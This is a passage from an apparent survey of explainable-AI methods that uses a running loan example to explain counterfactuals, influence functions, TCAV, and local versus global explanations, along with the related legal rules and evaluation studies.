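*Semi-factuals* explain a decision with an "even if" statement. Suppose the records also contain a refused application, (3, 2.5, 1), which scored 5.5. The lender could then say that it would have refused the applicant even with savings of 2.5. In principle, a semi-factual is the farthest example with the same output, but that could be someone with no income and enormous debts. KLEOR, a method by Cummins and Bridge, instead looks for cases that lie between the instance and its nearest unlike neighbour. Showing such a case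 alongside that neighbour gives a rough idea of where the decision changes, although a line between them may cross the model's decision boundary several times.

According to psychological research that the survey cites, counterfactuals strengthen the causal link people see between two things, and semi-factuals weaken it. A lender could therefore make low savings seem more or less decisive by choosing which kind of example to show.

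### Constructing a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed calculating the changed case instead of searching for it in the data. If *x* is the instance, *c* the counterfactual and *y*\* the desired output, their method solves

min over *c*, max over λ: λ × (*f*(*c*) − *y*\*)² + *d*(*x*, *c*)

The squared term penalises outputs far from the target, and the distance *d* penalises counterfactuals far from the instance. In practice, the software finds the best *c* for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. Searches from different random starting points can end at different counterfactuals, which the software can offer the user as alternatives.

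The refused applicant needs a score of 6. Changing one feature at a time, the applicant could reach it with savings of about 2.67, an income of 4 or a debt of 0. In the lender's units, the savings change is the smallest, at 0.67 against 1 for each of the others. But units are arbitrary, so Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD), the typical distance of its values from their median:

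*d*(*x*, *c*) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *c*ₖ| / MADₖ

Some counterfactual methods measure a change in a feature relative to how much that feature varies in a dataset, so a change counts as small if the feature varies a lot. The nearest counterfactual for the same applicant and the same model can therefore differ depending on which customers are in the dataset.

| MAD of income, savings and debt | Distance to income of 4 | Distance to savings of 2.67 | Distance to debt of 0 | Nearest |
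|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | Savings |
| 2, 0.5, 1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.00 | Income |
| 1, 0.5, 3 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.33 | Debt |

The software searches through perturbed copies, but its advice also depends on a comparison set and on how distance is measured. Adding up absolute changes favours altering few features, while straight-line distance favours small changes to several. Without rescaling, straight-line distance leads to about (3.24, 2.34, 0.79), which alters all three features.

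Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average (GPA), their score on the LSAT entrance exam and their race. For each student, they computed which changes to these inputs would have produced an average prediction. The results for two white students with above-average predictions were as follows.

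| Distance | Student with GPA 3.1 and LSAT 39.0 | Student with GPA 3.7 and LSAT 48.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, not rescaled | GPA 1.5, LSAT 38.4 | GPA −1.6, LSAT 45.9 |
| Squared changes, rescaled by each feature's spread | GPA 3.0, LSAT 34.0 | GPA 3.5, LSAT 33.1 |
| Absolute changes divided by the MAD | GPA 3.1, LSAT 34.0 | GPA 3.7, LSAT 32.4 |

GPA covers a much narrower range than the exam score, so without rescaling, the search counted large changes in GPA as small and even proposed a negative GPA.

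For the two Black students in the sample, every counterfactual with a valid value for race changed their race to white, which shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals did not change race, although they came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't change a feature is no evidence that the model ignores it.

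### Pertinent positives and negatives

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, argue that an explanation should also mention what is absent. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and a doctor may settle on flu because the patient has no chills and isn't coughing up sputum. Their Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) looks for both what must be present and what must be absent. A *pertinent positive* is a minimal part of the input that gets the same classification on its own. A *pertinent negative* is a minimal addition that would change the classification.

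To find a pertinent negative δ, CEM minimises

*w* × max(*s*₀(*x* + δ) − *s*₁(*x* + δ), −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖*x* + δ − AE(*x* + δ)‖₂²

Here *s*₀ is the score of the original class and *s*₁ is the highest score of any other class. The term with *w* falls as *s*₁ rises relative to *s*₀, and stops falling once *s*₁ exceeds *s*₀ by κ. The next two terms keep the addition small and limited to few features. AE is an *autoencoder*, a network trained to compress and reconstruct realistic inputs. It reconstructs unrealistic inputs badly, so the last term penalises them. For a pertinent positive, CEM runs the model on δ alone, restricts δ to what the input already contains, and favours a δ that keeps the original class.

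For the approved applicant, (2, 4, 0), the pertinent positive is an income of 2 and 3 of the 4 in savings, which together score exactly 6. The pertinent negative is any debt above 1, which would bring the score below 6. For the refused applicant, the pertinent positive is empty, because the lender would refuse an all-zero application too. The pertinent negative could be extra income or savings, but never a lower debt, because CEM only considers additions. The explanations CEM can find therefore depend on which value counts as "absent".

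Apart from this restriction, a pertinent negative resembles a counterfactual, and *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing one is equivalent to computing the other.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested CEM on handwritten digits. In a typical result, an image was a 3 partly because it lacked a short line that would have made it a 5. They also trained a network to classify a company's invoices as low, medium or high risk, and asked experts to judge the explanations for 45 of them. The experts accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, compared with 88.2% of the explanations from layer-wise relevance propagation and 86.6% of those from LIME. In a sample of 45, the gaps between the pertinent positives and the other two methods amount to one or two invoices.

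One medium-risk invoice was closer to high risk than to low risk, so its pertinent negative was that the vendor did not appear on a list of forbidden parties. This explains why the invoice wasn't high risk, but finding out why it wasn't low risk would require a different search.

### Counterfactuals that no training example supports

A model returns an output even in regions where it had no training data. It may approve inputs in a small region surrounded by refusals, and a search for the nearest counterfactual can end there. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* calls a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the model's decision boundary.

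The paper's test for unjustified counterfactuals starts from the correctly classified training example of another class that is closest to the instance. It draws many random points at least as close to the instance as this example, runs the model on them and keeps those the model assigns to the example's class. It then links points that are close together. A point is justified if a chain of links connects it to the training example. For the remaining points, the test widens the search to more distant training examples. If a group of points stops growing before it reaches one, the test counts the group as unjustified.

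A further experiment tested three existing methods only on instances where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

| Data and model | Instances with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average unjustified share nearby | Justified outputs of the three methods in high-risk areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial data), random forest | 37% | 7.0% | 67–83% |
| Boston house prices, support vector classifier | 29% | 6.1% | 93–100% |
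| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 16.0% | 84–100% |
| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94–98% |

The pockets are common, but the methods' counterfactuals fell in them less often than one would expect from the first two columns of figures. In the reoffending data, at least 94% of the counterfactuals were justified even in high-risk areas. The worst result was 63%, on a small dataset of iris flowers. The researchers designed the test for data with few features, so it provides little evidence about images or text.

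Justification is also a weak requirement. In the loan model, all approvals form one connected region, so one correct approval in the training data is enough to justify every counterfactual. One such counterfactual is an applicant with an income of 100, savings of 0.08 and a debt of 1, who scores 6 but probably resembles no customer the lender has had.

### Constraints, feasible paths and real cases

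CEM uses an autoencoder to discourage unrealistic counterfactuals. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) lets users rule them out by writing linear constraints, which can record background knowledge such as that a person's age cannot fall. The software then searches for the closest counterfactual that satisfies the constraints. It works on decision trees, so for any other model it needs a tree that imitates the model accurately. User constraints have become standard. State and colleagues compare eleven methods that produce counterfactual examples for tabular data, and nine accept constraints, though the method of Wachter and colleagues does not.

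A realistic end point may still be out of reach. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of low-skilled mortgage applicants who hear that they should double their salary, which may be hard without first gaining skills. FACE therefore looks for a path through regions where there are many similar people. It treats the training examples as points in a network and removes links that the user considers infeasible. It then finds the cheapest route from the instance to an example with the desired output. In the version that *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) describes, the cost of a link is

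∫ −log *p*(γ(*t*)) × ‖γ′(*t*)‖ *dt*

where γ is the straight line between two examples and *p* is the estimated density of the data. Long links and links through sparse regions cost more. Comparing all pairs of examples takes a lot of memory, and *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used only a sample of the data for this reason. The stops on a FACE path are also usually records of different people. They show that people exist at each stage, not that anyone has moved from one stage to the next.

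*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* concludes that using training examples seems necessary for now, even though people explaining a model don't always have them. Real examples are plausible by definition, but they are rarely both close to the instance and different in only a few features. For images and other complex data, *Natural Example-Based Explainability* describes a choice between plausible real examples and constructed ones that are closer to the instance and change fewer features.

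*Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) offers a compromise by reusing pairs of real cases that already make good counterfactuals. Suppose the lender once refused (4, 1, 1) and approved (4, 3, 1), which differ only in savings. Using this pair as a template, the software keeps the new applicant's income and debt and copies the approved applicant's savings. The result, (3, 3, 1), scores 7 and passes. The savings figure is higher than necessary, but it comes from a real approval. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) extends the method to several template pairs, which gives more candidates and a better chance that one works.

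### Prototypes and criticisms

Prototypes describe a whole dataset or class. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, argue that typical examples alone give too simple a picture, so their method, MMD-critic, also selects *criticisms*, examples that the prototypes fail to represent. As *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) explains, MMD-critic chooses *m* prototypes *z* from *n* data points *x* to minimise

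MMD² = (1/*m*²) Σ *k*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) − (2/*mn*) Σ *k*(*z*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + (1/*n*²) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The function *k* measures how similar two examples are. Near-duplicate prototypes raise MMD² through the sum over pairs of prototypes, while prototypes that resemble many data points lower it through the middle sum. The last sum is the same for every choice of prototypes. The software starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the example that lowers MMD² the most.

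*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applied MMD-critic to CIFAR, a dataset of small photographs. The method's criticisms included many aeroplanes on white backgrounds, which suggests that most aeroplanes in the dataset appear against the sky. This result describes the photographs and doesn't show whether a classifier trained on them relies on the sky. Testing that requires running the classifier on the criticisms or using its internal values to select the examples.

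### Influential training examples

A training example that resembles the input may have had little effect on what the model learned. *Influence functions* estimate how a prediction would change if the developer retrained the model without one training example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this method from statistics to modern machine learning.

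Training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average *loss*, a measure of the model's error. If a training example *z* gets slightly more weight, the best parameters shift a little, and so does the loss *L* on a test example. The rate of change is

*I*(*z*, *z*_test) = −∇*L*(*z*_test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The gradients ∇*L* here are slopes with respect to the parameters, not the input features. *H* is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Removing one of the *n* training examples lowers its weight by 1/*n*, so the test loss changes by about −*I*/*n*.

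A model with a single parameter shows how good the approximation is. Suppose a lender predicts that every bad loan will lose the average of three past losses, 1, 2 and 6, which is 3, and measures error as half the squared difference between the predicted and actual loss. The influence formula estimates that removing the loss of 6 would lower the prediction to 2, but it would actually fall to 1.5, so the estimated change is two thirds of the real one. With a thousand past losses, the estimated and real changes would differ by only 0.1%.

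Influence and similarity can point to quite different training examples. Koh and Liang found a training image of a 7 that made their model less likely to recognise another 7, because the two images were very different as inputs to the model. For a simple digit classifier, their influence estimates closely matched the effects of removing training images and retraining it.

For a network with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid storing it by computing only its products with vectors, and newer methods approximate it. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, neither of which generally holds for neural networks. Bae and colleagues concluded in 2022 that for these networks the formula instead approximates the *proximal Bregman response function*. This function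 describes roughly how a trained model would change if it had to fit one example less well while staying close to its current parameters and other predictions.

Even exact retraining may be a poor standard. Its result varies with the randomness of training, and removing one example may have no effect if many others contain the same information.

### Influence functions in language models

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on small language models, using cases where they knew which kind of training sentence mattered. They collected every sentence they could find in the training data that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then trained one model with these sentences and another without them. They kept only the test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not. They then counted how many of the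 ten training sentences with the highest influence showed that pattern or fact.

The best approximations reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 51% for word order in certain questions and for words such as "anymore", 30% for words such as "himself", and at most 35% for facts. A standard keyword search found the "himself" sentences perfectly, matched the best influence method on the questions and did worse on the rest.

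To get these results, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct test sentence minus their influence on an incorrect version. For "himself" and "anymore", ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough. Someone explaining an ordinary output has no ready-made incorrect version to use in this calculation.

Some of the misses are meaningful, since "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Results for facts were harder to interpret. With a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers attribute to a step that gives short texts more weight. But the model may also have learned many facts indirectly, since removing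 the relevant sentences only reduced its accuracy from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts with enough support in Wikipedia.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) offers some support for the indirect explanation in the case of grammar. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, removing highly influential sentences that didn't contain the grammatical pattern hurt accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

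Earlier results on larger models were also mixed. Ruis and colleagues reported in 2025 that documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases for models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. That year, Chang and colleagues found that their influence method, TrackStar, was worse than keyword search at finding text that states a fact.

Finding relevant examples isn't enough for developers who want to change a model's behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting training data. Different methods can also attribute a model's behaviour to different data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick the method that supports a claim they already want to make, such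 as one about whose data shaped a model.

### Concepts defined by examples

Users can also supply their own examples to ask about a property that isn't among the model's features. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors* (TCAV) for this purpose. To find out whether stripes matter when a model recognises zebras, a user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. In some experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough.

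The software runs the network on both sets and records the values in one layer. It fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets, and takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the concept vector *v*. For an image *x*, the sensitivity of class *k* to the concept is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*ₖ(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

where *a*(*x*) are the layer's values and *h*ₖ computes the logit of the class from them. This is a slope, like those in a saliency map, but it points towards "more striped" instead of "brighter pixel". The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which the slope is positive.

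The loan model has no hidden layers, but the calculation also works on its inputs. Suppose examples of thrifty applicants give the vector (0, 0.8, −0.6), meaning more savings and less debt. The refused applicant's gradient is (2, 3, −2), so the sensitivity is 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.6. The sensitivity is positive for every applicant, so the TCAV score is 1. The score would still be 1 if the slopes were a thousand times smaller, because it depends only on the signs of the sensitivities.

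Any set of photographs produces a vector, so the vector may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time, and discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. They confirmed some expected links in two widely used image networks, including red with fire engines and stripes with zebras.

A concept vector can also represent more than the user intended. When researchers sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the photographs used to define the concept showed suits and ties. The vector also depends on the images the examples are compared with. Comparing striped images with dotted and meshed ones gives a vector that separates stripes from other patterns, while comparing them with random photographs may give one that partly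 represents patterns in general.

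## Why most explanations concern a single prediction

Gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals explain one prediction at a time, while TCAV scores a whole class of images. Most published applications of explainable AI include explanations of single predictions. Saarela and Podgorelec (2024), in *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 512 journal articles from 2021 to early 2024 that applied explainable AI to practical problems. Of these articles, 53% used only local explanations, which concern single predictions, and another 29% combined local and global ones. Across all the articles, 79% used only post-hoc methods.

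Local explanations are even more common in studies that test explanations on people. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 such studies, of which 69 used only local explanations, 4 used only global ones and 9 used both.

Reviews of prediction models, unlike reviews of explainable AI, mostly find explanations of whole models. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review of 121 studies, found that 61 used some explanation method. Of these, 45 ranked the features by importance, which normally describes a whole model, while 9 used SHAP and 1 used LIME. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) found explanations in 64 of 75 studies on sepsis in intensive care, usually as a global ranking. Saarela and Podgorelec searched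 only for articles that mentioned explainable AI by name, so they would have missed many papers that simply list their most important variables.

Researchers can also use a local method to explain a model's overall behavior. In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, another 2026 review, 21 of the 22 studies with explanations used SHAP, but mostly displayed the values in charts that rank features across a whole dataset. The figures for local methods therefore overstate how often people want to explain an individual prediction.

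### Questions about one's own case

People affected by a decision usually ask about their own case. A refused loan applicant wants to know why that application failed, not how the lender treats income on average. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) gives this as the reason users often find local explanations more intuitive, though it relies on research from 2016. The reason fits healthcare well, since 50 of the 82 user studies concerned decision support, where a clinician typically diagnoses or treats one patient at a time.

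It fits less well elsewhere, because the people affected by a prediction are often not the audience for its explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project with post-hoc explanations. Respondents could name more than one intended audience, and about 62% chose machine learning specialists, 50% experts in other fields and only 29% non-experts.

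The respondents' most common goals were understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust, at 59% each. Patterns in data involve many cases, yet 71% of respondents had used feature attribution, whose best-known methods explain one prediction at a time. The survey was small and most respondents were academics, but it suggests that many people use these methods to answer questions about many cases.

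### Simpler functions near one input

A complex model can be almost linear in a small region. Near the refused applicant, (3, 2, 1), the gradient gives a linear approximation of the loan score:

*g* = 2 × income + 3 × savings − 2 × debt − 6

If income and savings each change by at most half a unit, this formula is off by at most 0.25 points. If applicants' incomes and savings are spread evenly and independently from 0 to 4, the best single linear formula for all of them is 2 × income + 2 × savings − 2 × debt − 4. That formula is off by 4 points for an applicant with no income and no savings. With a pass mark of 6, an error that large can easily change the decision.

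This advantage helps explain the appeal of gradients and of LIME with a narrow neighbourhood. It doesn't explain the popularity of SHAP, whose perturbed copies may be far from the instance. SHAP is local only in the sense that it explains one output.

Global explanations face a more basic obstacle with images and text, because the same position in the input can hold different content in each example. A lender can ask how income affects scores in general, but the top-left pixel may show sky in one photograph and a wall in the next. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) accordingly considers local methods particularly suitable for images and text, and global methods for structured data such as tables.

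### Data and computing time

Global methods need a sample of inputs, while a gradient can be computed from a single one. SHAP and LIME also explain single predictions, but SHAP needs reference data, and LIME's software for tabular data uses the values in each column. Many users of SHAP and LIME already have the dataset that a global method would require.

TCAV needs examples of each concept, though sometimes only a few dozen. Newer methods such as *sparse autoencoders* need none, because they find recurring patterns in a network's internal values without labels. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences. About 31% were primarily about concept-based methods, including sparse autoencoders, and 18% about feature attribution. Of the practitioners they surveyed, however, 29% used concept-based methods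 and 71% used attribution.

Explaining many predictions takes a lot of computation, even though explaining one may not. According to *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026), the default settings require 500 extra runs of the model per explanation for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME. Explaining 1,000 decisions would therefore take 500,000 runs with SHAP or 5 million with LIME.

Their own method, RoT, needs no extra runs. It fits one simple model to the outputs that the original model has already produced for a dataset:

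*C*(*x*) ≈ *F*(*G* + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)), summed over whichever features are known

Here *C* is the original model, *G* is the starting value when nothing is known about the instance, and *F* turns the sum into a probability if necessary. During fitting, the software hides random subsets of features, so that each *f*ⱼ is fitted to estimate how much knowing feature *j* should change a guess about the output. The values *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) are then a local explanation for any instance.

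RoT's scores for predictions of court rulings matched the passages people marked as important about as well as SHAP's did (0.77 against 0.74, with 0.47 for random scores). Agreement with people doesn't establish that the scores are faithful to the model. RoT also measures something different from SHAP, and can assign importance to information the original model never received if that information helps to predict the model's outputs.

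### Popular software

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked people why they had chosen their method. The most common answers were that it was easy to implement or well documented (53%) and that it was popular (47%). Only 29% mentioned rigorous research. Rawal and colleagues produced local attributions partly because they are popular, easy to use and don't require retraining the model.

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports 193 million downloads of the SHAP package by February 2024, compared with 1.5 million for DiCE, a package that generates counterfactuals. Automated installations inflate such counts, but probably not enough to account for a hundredfold difference. Habit may also play a part. More than 58% of the articles in Saarela and Podgorelec's review did not evaluate their explanations, so many researchers seem to add a familiar chart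 without checking whether it suits their question.

Convenience probably explains why SHAP is ahead of other local methods. It explains less well why local methods are ahead of global ones, because scikit-learn, a standard machine learning library, has built-in functions for two of the main global methods.

### Legal rights

Laws on automated decisions mostly give rights to individuals. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses an applicant must give reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

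In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. As State and colleagues explain, it mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in Recital 71, which is not binding, so scholars disagreed about whether the right existed. In its 2025 judgment on the refused phone contract, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU court derived a right to an explanation from Article 15, a binding article that entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in such decisions. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests.

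Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, a right to an explanation. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* describes this as a duty on the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The Act also requires developers to document a system's design and logic and to give the organisations that use it guidance on interpreting its outputs. These duties on developers call for something closer to a global explanation.

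Legal requirements are probably not the main reason local methods are popular. Only 9% of the practitioners in the 2026 survey named regulatory compliance as a goal. LIME and SHAP appeared in 2016 and 2017, before the GDPR took effect in 2018. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, decades before either method appeared.

### What a local explanation cannot establish

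A second lender that used the linear formula *g* for all its applicants would give the refused applicant the same score as the first lender, 4, and the same gradient, (2, 3, −2). Occlusion with zeros couldn't distinguish the lenders either, because the two formulas agree whenever income is 3 or savings are 2, and occlusion changes only one feature at a time. But an applicant with no income, savings of 4 and no debt would score 0 with the first lender and 6 with the second, which is enough for approval.

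SHAP does show this difference, because some of its perturbed copies change income and savings together. With the all-zero application as the reference, its attribution is (3, 3, −2) for the first lender and (6, 6, −2) for the second.

A third lender uses the original formula for incomes up to 5 but ignores savings for anyone who earns more, scoring them as income − 2 × debt. With the all-zero reference, every copy of the refused application has an income of 0 or 3, so SHAP, LIME and occlusion return identical results for the first and third lenders. But an applicant with an income of 6, savings of 2 and a debt of 1 would score 10 with the first lender and 4 with the third.

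All of these explanations can be perfectly faithful for the refused applicant, but they can mislead someone who generalises from them, for example by concluding that the third lender rewards savings. An auditor would have to examine an applicant with a high income to discover the exception, and nothing in the first explanation indicates which applicants to examine.

### From local explanations to a global one

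The most common way to get a global explanation from local ones is to average the size of each feature's SHAP values. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), which uses SHAP to explain a detector of AI-written peer reviews, gives the formula as

*G*ⱼ = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ |φⱼ(*x*ᵢ)|

where φⱼ(*x*ᵢ) is the attribution of feature *j* for instance *i*, and *N* is the number of instances.

Taking the absolute value of each attribution before averaging prevents positive and negative attributions from cancelling out. Suppose the reference is an applicant with an income of 3, savings of 3 and a debt of 1, who scores 7. The attribution of savings is −3 for an applicant who differs only in having savings of 2, and +3 for one who differs only in having savings of 4. The plain average is 0, which makes savings look irrelevant, while the average absolute value is 3.

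But the average size doesn't show the direction of the effect or how many people it concerns. A feature that contributes 30 points for one applicant in ten and nothing for the others also has an average of 3, which is a reason to plot the individual values as well. *Development and explainability of a machine learning prediction model*, a study of prostate inflammation, supplements its bar chart of averages with a *beeswarm plot*, in which each dot is one patient's SHAP value, coloured by whether the feature's value is high or low. Such a plot would reveal the one applicant in ten, but not which combination of features produced a large value.

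A user can also read a few well-chosen local explanations instead of averaging all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a method for this, SP-LIME, in their original paper on LIME. It arranges the explanations in a table *W* with one row per instance and one column per feature, and calculates each feature's overall importance as

*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ |*W*ᵢⱼ|)

The user decides how many explanations to read. SP-LIME then selects instances one at a time, each time adding the one whose explanation covers the most feature importance not covered by earlier selections. This avoids repeatedly showing the same few features. In an experiment in the paper that introduced SP-LIME, people were better at picking the more trustworthy of two text classifiers when SP-LIME chose the examples than when the examples were random. However, SP-LIME can't show a region where the model behaves differently if none of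 the explanations it chooses from comes from that region.

Grouping similar explanations can reveal a pattern in a model's behaviour that averaging them would hide. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered heat maps for photographs that a classifier had labelled as horses. In one cluster, the heat maps highlighted a source tag at the edge of the picture instead of the horse. The clusters show that a model uses different strategies for different inputs, but a person still has to work out what each cluster means.

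### Global methods that do not start from local explanations

According to Saarela and Podgorelec, the most common global methods that work with any model are partial dependence plots, accumulated local effects and permutation importance.

A *partial dependence plot* shows how the model's average output changes with one feature. For each value *v* of feature *j*, the software gives every instance in a dataset that value and averages the outputs:

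PDⱼ(*v*) = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ with feature *j* set to *v*)

If the dataset consists of the refused applicant, (3, 2, 1), and the approved one, (2, 4, 0), their scores at an income of *v* are 2*v* − 2 and 4*v*. The partial dependence is their average, 3*v* − 1. At an income of 3 it equals 8, well above the pass mark, although the refused applicant has that income and scores 4. The slope of 3 is also wrong for both applicants, whose scores rise by 2 and 4 per unit of income. If a feature raised the output for half the instances and lowered it equally for the rest, the plot would be flat.

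*Individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plots draw a separate curve for each instance. This reveals interactions that the average hides, but the plots become hard to read when there are many curves. Both ICE and partial dependence plots also combine each value of the plotted feature with every applicant's other features, so they may rely on the model's outputs for unrealistic applicants.

*Accumulated local effects* (ALE) reduce this problem. The software divides a feature's range into intervals. For each interval, it takes only the instances whose values fall there, changes the feature's value from the interval's lower edge to its upper edge, and averages the change in output. It then adds up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest.

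Suppose half of the applicants earn between 0 and 2 and have savings of 1, and the other half earn between 2 and 4 and have savings of 4. Partial dependence rises by 2.5 points per unit of income at every income level, because it always averages over both groups. With one interval for each group, ALE rises by 1 point per unit up to an income of 2 and by 4 points per unit after that. These slopes match how the model's output changes for people who actually have those incomes.

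However, the ALE curve joins effects that apply to different people. It rises by 5 points between incomes of 1 and 3, but someone with savings of 1 who got that raise would gain only 2 points. The curve shows the effect of the raise only if savings also changed as income rose.

*Permutation importance* measures how much the model's error increases when the software shuffles one column of the data, so that each instance gets another instance's value:

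importance of *j* = error with column *j* shuffled − error with the original data

Permutation importance requires the correct answers as well as the inputs. A lender predicting repayment knows the outcome only for people who received a loan, so it can't calculate the importance for refused applicants. The method also measures how shuffling a feature affects the model's accuracy, rather than its outputs. If a model relies heavily on a feature that is pure noise, shuffling that column can change many predictions without making them worse on average, and the importance will be close to zero. Like partial dependence, shuffling creates unrealistic combinations of values when features are correlated.

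### Comparisons of local and global explanations

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) compared the local methods SHAP, LIME and DiCE with two global methods, partial dependence and permutation importance. GPT-5.4, prompted to act as a developer, data scientist, manager or end user, rated explanations of four types of model for tabular data on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What GPT-5.4 rated | Local methods | Global methods |
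|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 5.04 | 4.99 |
| Clarity | 5.72 | 5.58 |
| Enough information to judge the prediction | 4.20 | 3.61 |
| Help in trusting the model to the right degree | 3.69 | 4.11 |
| Help in deciding what to do | 2.94 | 2.68 |
| Insight into the model's workings | 2.91 | 3.60 |
| Faithfulness | 4.08 | 4.91 |
| Overall understandability | 4.82 | 4.85 |

The largest difference was in faithfulness, but it is less informative than it looks because GPT-5.4 saw the explanation and a description of the task but could not test the model. For SHAP and LIME, its faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation (−0.13) with the results of a deletion test. SHAP also received the highest faithfulness rating of all five methods, so LIME and DiCE must have lowered the average for local methods. A different selection of local methods could have reversed the result. Local methods unsurprisingly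 scored higher on providing enough information, since the question was about the model's prediction.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also recruited 48 people, but these participants rated only SHAP and DiCE explanations, all for one customer of a telecoms company, so the study provides no evidence about whether people prefer local or global explanations. The participants' average ratings correlated positively with GPT-5.4's (0.69). The correlation was strongly negative (−0.89) for ratings of whether an explanation helped with deciding what to do, but this figure comes from just four explanations.

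Few studies seem to have directly compared global and local explanations by testing them on people. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) mentions one experiment, published by Wang and Yin in 2021, that compared global feature importance with local methods such as counterfactuals and similar examples. Participants predicted reoffending and identified the type of forest on a piece of land. Local feature attributions did best on the reoffending task, where participants had some relevant knowledge. On the forest task, where they had little, many of the explanations met none of the researchers' criteria for a helpful explanation.

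State and colleagues showed experts on law and AI several types of explanation of a credit decision, including local and global SHAP explanations. They collected nine questionnaires and interviewed six of the experts. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not conclude that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help a customer exercise their rights, such as contesting the decision, which the choice between a local and a global method doesn't determine.

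### One prompt at a time in language models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs*, which trace the steps a language model takes from a prompt to its next token. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, made of units that respond to more recognisable patterns than the original neurons do. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its graph led from units associated with Dallas to units associated with Texas, and then to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern inside the model with one for California, the model answered Sacramento.

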